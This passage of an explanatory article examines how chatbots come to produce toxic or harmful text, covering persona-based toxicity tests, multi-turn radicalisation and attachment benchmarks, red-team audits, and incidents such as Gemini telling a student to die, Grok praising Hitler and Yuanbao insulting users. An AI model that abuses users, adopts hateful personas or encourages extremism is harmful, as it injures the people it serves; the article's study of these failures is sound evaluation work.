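The researchers also tried a remedy that resembles word swapping. They fine-tuned the model to give both versions of each tweet the rating it had given the standard English version. If the standard version scored 4 for intelligence and the other 2, the target was 4 for both. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them. Instructing the model to be fair was even less reliable. Training that targets covert prejudice therefore seems to reduce it, but the improvement does not fully carry over even to a slightly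 different question about the same tweets. These results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Speaking as someone else

Developers often assign a chatbot a character through the system message, a hidden instruction that applies to the whole conversation. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) tested 90 such personas by instructing ChatGPT to speak exactly like a given person. ChatGPT then wrote about 123 subjects, including genders and races, and continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The test measured the wording of the output, which in the worst case was six times as toxic as without a persona.

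Toxicity varied widely between personas and depended strongly on ChatGPT's opinion of the person. Some of this toxicity follows directly from the instruction, because faithfully imitating an abusive person means producing abusive text. InstructGPT similarly became more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to produce biased text. Imitating an abusive person can be useful, for example to a novelist writing a villain. But ChatGPT was also more toxic about some groups than others without being instructed to be, which is harder to defend.

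The 2023 version of ChatGPT is long out of date. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on newer models, and it also puts them in a role, that of a persuader. The researchers asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, an improvement on earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers did not have to disguise what they wanted. Whether a model stayed safe in a harmful role thus depended heavily on its developer, at least in February 2026. The test measures willingness to encourage harm, so it does not show whether personas still make these models' wording more abusive.

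### Grievances and attachment over many turns

Perspective would give a low score to a reply that calmly agrees with a user that violence is justified. Such replies are most likely to matter in long conversations, where a user returns to the same grievance and a model that tends to agree can reinforce it. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation tested 11 chatbots for this with Elevate, a benchmark it developed. The foundation grew out of the response to the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand.

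Windeler and Rice describe how the test was developed in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* The developers used public information about real cases to write opening messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send. A panel that included people who work with former extremists checked whether the messages were realistic. An AI system then played the user in a conversation with each chatbot, and judges scored the chatbot's replies against a set of criteria.

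Some of the simulated users look for information, and the chatbot has to notice when it should refuse or give only part of an answer. Others express a grievance, and the chatbot can fail by endorsing an extremist idea or making the user's views more extreme, even if it gives no dangerous information. Elevate therefore measures encouragement of harm, which toxicity scores and refusal tests would not capture well.

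It is often unclear where venting ends and radicalisation begins, and the judges did not always agree. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz that a chatbot fails a conversation if a majority of judges fail it. This choice has a large effect on borderline cases. If three judges each had a 40% chance of failing a certain kind of reply, independently of one another, a chatbot would fail 35% of such conversations under the majority rule, 6% if all three had to fail it, and 78% if one objection were enough. Scores from Elevate are therefore better suited to comparing chatbots than to estimating how often they would do harm.

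Extra turns raise the chance of at least one failure, just as extra continuations of a prompt do. With a 2% chance of a harmful reply at every turn, about 22% of 12-turn conversations would include one, even if the model stayed equally safe throughout. The model may also become less safe as a conversation goes on, because each reply depends on all the text so far, including the model's own earlier replies. Once it has agreed with a user several times, further agreement is a natural continuation. To tell these effects apart, a test needs to compare early turns with late ones, or conversations that escalate with conversations of the same length that do not.

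*CoMPASS* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. It tests whether models reinforce a user's emotional attachment to the chatbot, which is closer to encouragement of harm than to abuse. A language model plays one of four types of user, who either becomes more attached in one of four ways or, in the control condition, does not. The researchers ran each combination five times on each of eight leading models, which gave 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. With only five runs, one conversation changes a combination's result for a model by 20 percentage points, so averages over many combinations are more reliable than the result for any single combination.

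*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four consumer chatbots, with whatever guardrails the companies run, in May and June 2026 against the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. In sustained conversations, about a third of the attacks ended with the chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. But the products differed greatly. When the researchers put one request to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT came somewhere in between. The testers were trying to get harmful content, so ordinary users would see it far less often. The overall rate also does not show how many attacks would have worked in a single message.

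Longer conversations can also help a model, because they give it more evidence of where the conversation is heading. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a study in which Claude challenged the user's framing as it developed and encouraged the user to have difficult conversations with people they trusted. The study assessed only the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show whether a real user would have changed their mind.

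## What have chatbots in public use shown?

Chatbots in public use sometimes abuse people who did nothing to provoke them. Few cases are well documented, however, and some had causes other than the model's training. Companies also add safeguards and instructions to a model, which can hide its faults or create new ones. A chatbot's public record therefore shows what people read, but it is weak evidence about whether filtered data or a harm-reduction objective worked.

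### What surrounds the model

A chatbot's model usually receives much more text than the message a user types. The company puts a system message, also called a system prompt, before the user's message. The program may also add search results, or notes from the user's earlier conversations (a feature called memory). The model continues all of this text, so a hateful web page among the search results can affect a reply much as a hateful message can. A guardrail may then block the reply before anyone sees it, though guardrails make more errors about some groups than others.

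Two chatbots can therefore have the same record for different reasons. Suppose one model writes an abusive reply in one of every 1,000 conversations and its guardrail stops 99% of them. Another model writes one in every 50,000 conversations and its guardrail stops half. Users of either product see one abusive reply per 100,000 conversations, although the first model is 50 times as likely to write one.

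Anthropic's products show that a chatbot's output can change without any retraining. The company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how, when the earlier Fable 5 launched, an older model answered queries on some sensitive topics, in under 5% of sessions on average. A log of Fable 5 sessions would therefore include some replies from the older model.

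A chatbot's replies also depend on its system prompt. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that some replies on child safety needed improvement. The company largely dealt with both problems by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. Another business that builds a chatbot on the same model would have to write its own instructions to address them.

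### Tay and Gemini

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted on Twitter in 2016, predates the kind of language model discussed so far. Neowin's *Microsoft* reports that Tay gave offensive answers when people raised taboo subjects, and that users could make it repeat whatever they wrote. Some of its most hateful tweets only repeated what users had written, but they spread without that context. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised.

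Tay's repeat function was a design fault that better training data would not have fixed. A check on outgoing tweets might have caught the worst of them. The offensive answers are harder to attribute because they could have come from Tay's training, its instructions or what users had taught it.

In November 2024, a 29-year-old student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the challenges facing older adults. Gemini called him "a waste of time and resources" and "a burden on society", and asked him to die. The student told CBS News, in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, that he had done nothing to provoke the reply. Some people online suspected that he had manipulated the chatbot. Google did not answer questions about whether that was possible, but said that the reply broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

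The reply was coherent and addressed to a human reader, so it was a poor example of the "non-sensical" text that Google said language models sometimes produce. The phrase about being a burden also fits the subject of the homework, so Gemini may have continued a theme from the conversation in a hostile tone.

If the student's account is right, at least two layers of protection failed, because the model wrote the message and the safety filters that Google says Gemini has did not stop it. The message contains no swear words, so a filter that looks for them would have missed it. Google has not explained why the model wrote it, and nobody outside the company can tell whether different training data would have prevented it.

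### Grok's instructions

The best-explained case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user tags Grok in a public thread, it replies with a post, and its input includes what other people have already written in the thread.

xAI traced the behaviour to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed in place for 16 hours. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what each one does, and identified three lines as the main culprits. One encouraged Grok not to worry about offending "people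 who are politically correct". Another instructed it to match the tone and context of a post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

When a thread is hateful, the instruction to match its tone favours a hateful reply. xAI says these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The company removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

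xAI attributed the failure to Grok's instructions. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk was less sure, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post). He expected the next base model to be much better.

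The two explanations are compatible. The ablations are good evidence that the instructions triggered the behaviour in this model, but they do not show that every model would have praised Hitler if given the same instructions. Following instructions well can be a weakness, as it was for InstructGPT when prompts asked for biased text. How extreme a model's output becomes presumably also depends on its training. xAI could test this by giving the same instructions and threads to models with different training.

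Grok's instructions had caused trouble before. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In February, an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

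The July case also shows that outsiders can misjudge the cause of a failure even when the system prompt is public. Just before the incident, xAI had added a line to its public instructions that encouraged politically incorrect claims. That line is not among the three that xAI identified as causes, although an outsider would naturally have blamed it.

Correcting the instructions did not make Grok reliably refuse requests for hate speech. In March 2026, users asked it for "vulgar" comments and got profane, racist replies about Islam and Hinduism, as Harris (2026) reports in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. The users supplied the hostile instruction themselves, and no guardrail stopped the posts. A representative of X later told British MPs that the posts were unacceptable and that the company was working on "robust guardrails", according to Sky News'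 *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026).

### Yuanbao's insults

In early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, an AI assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, to debug and change some code. Yuanbao told the user to "get lost" and asked, "Can't you debug it yourself?" The user reported two such replies within two hours and shared a screen recording. According to the user's post, as described in The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language.

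Tencent apologised and promised to improve the model, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). It blamed a rare malfunction of the model and ruled out both the users' actions and human intervention. The next month, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year picture and requested several changes. The picture he got contained an obscene insult about his mother instead of a festive greeting. This time Tencent blamed abnormal output over several turns of conversation, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

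If Tencent is right, the model failed during ordinary use, without a hostile user or a faulty instruction. Tests made up of harmful requests would not have found this failure. Both incidents happened while someone was repeatedly asking for corrections, which can make people lose patience. The model may have learned from human writing to respond with irritation in such exchanges, but this is only a guess, because Tencent has not published a detailed cause.

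An output check also failed or was missing. "Get lost" is open abuse, which a toxicity classifier should catch. The New Year insult may have been harder to catch, because a guardrail that checks only text replies would miss words inside a picture.

### Rare events at scale

Tencent called the January replies a "low-probability anomaly", which is probably true but not very reassuring, because a widely used chatbot can still produce many of them. At a rate of one abusive reply per 100,000 conversations, it would write 1,000 in 100 million. Most people would never see one, but a few screenshots could still appear every week.

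The rate also depends on whether it counts replies or conversations. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. If each conversation had five replies, and every reply carried the same independent risk, about 43 in 100,000 conversations would contain a violation, or 43,000 in 100 million. Some of these violations would be harassing text that the user had asked for, so the chatbot itself would insult fewer people than that.

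We cannot tell from news reports how often chatbots give harmful replies. A reply becomes news if it is shocking and someone posts it, and reporters rarely know how many conversations went well. Two reports about Yuanbao and one about Gemini therefore do not show that Yuanbao is the more abusive product.

### What conversation logs show

Public collections of conversations are more useful than screenshots because they also include ordinary conversations. The best known is WildChat, which contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in exchange for sharing their chats. Automatic classifiers flag roughly a tenth of the users' messages and a smaller share of ChatGPT's replies.

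Those shares are far higher than OpenAI's 8.6 in 100,000, but they measure something different. A classifier can flag a sexual story or a translated insult that the user wanted, and neither is an attack on the user. People who choose a free service that publishes their chats may also make different requests than people who use ChatGPT for work. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they also involve much older models.

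Classifier errors are a bigger obstacle to measuring rare abuse. If ten of a million replies are abusive, a classifier that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,010 replies, of which about 10,000 are harmless. The measured toxicity rate would be about 1%, a thousand times the true rate. People would have to read the flagged replies to find the ten abusive ones.

Users are also often abusive. About a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a report covered in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). The researchers analysed 8 million messages from conversations with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT between September 2025 and September 2026, according to *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026). This finding is about users' messages, not chatbots' replies. But it means that a toxicity rate for whole conversations is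 a poor measure of a model, because a conversation can count as toxic even if the chatbot stayed polite throughout.

### The rates that developers publish

Developers test their models on requests they expect to cause trouble. Anthropic's standard tests cover areas in its usage policy, such as illegal drugs, along with bias and users' wellbeing. On requests that break the policy, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gave a harmless response 97.84% of the time. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 99.2% of the time, according to a summary of the system card by hugobowne, in *Section 8*. The failure rate nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

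Later Claude models have not improved steadily on this measure either. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns, and it rarely refused harmless requests. The safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests, so results for the model alone can differ from results for the product.

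A failure rate of 2.2% does not mean that 2.2% of ordinary replies are harmful. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary requests that are harmful, $a$ the model's failure rate on harmful requests and $b$ its failure rate on harmless ones. The rate in ordinary use is then

$$r = q\,a + (1-q)\,b.$$

Tests like Anthropic's estimate $a$. If $a$ is 2.2%, the first term gives 2.2 harmful replies per 100,000 requests when one request in 1,000 is harmful, and 22 when one in 100 is. These figures assume that the test requests resemble the harmful requests people really make. The messages from Gemini and Yuanbao belong to the second term, which a test of harmful requests cannot measure.

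The choice of prompts can greatly change a published failure rate. On OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts, GPT-5.5 and its predecessors had harassment failure rates more than 2,000 times the rate forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary conversations. Most of that gap comes from the choice of prompts, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly differ in ordinary use. Replaying past conversations comes much closer to measuring $r$, although it still depends on automatic labels.

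Google's results are harder to compare. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gives safety results as changes from the previous model, so readers cannot work out how often Gemini fails. Figures from a single company can also mislead if the set of tests changes. If a model fails 1% of the time in each of nine equally weighted categories, adding a tenth category with a 10% failure rate raises the average to 1.9%, although the model is the same. Mythos Preview's tests included a new category for illegal and controlled substances and divided some older categories differently.

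A chatbot may have a low average rate of harmful output and still help someone determined to misuse it. In its November 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the US Government Accountability Office found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out an attack.

### What outsiders cannot measure

Outside researchers can send prompts to a chatbot, but they cannot see a representative sample of other people's conversations. They therefore don't know $q$ or $b$, and can estimate $a$ only for requests they write themselves. Measuring a rare failure directly takes a very large sample. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 contains abuse, a researcher would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no abuse. Only the company has such a sample, and users have good reasons not to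 want it published.

Companies also know how often their guardrails block replies, but outsiders usually don't. A fall in abusive replies could mean that a new model is better or that the company has made its guardrail stricter. Outsiders testing the public product can't tell which unless blocked replies look different from the model's own refusals.

The link to training data is even harder to establish. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier report from the same office, notes that commercial developers do not fully disclose what they train on. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Yuanbao's training data included exchanges like the one in which it insulted a programmer, or whether a filter had removed most of them. Publishing the data would help but would not show the filter's effect. To measure that, a company would have to run the same conversations through two versions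 of the model, one trained with the filter and one without, and keep the system prompt and guardrails the same.
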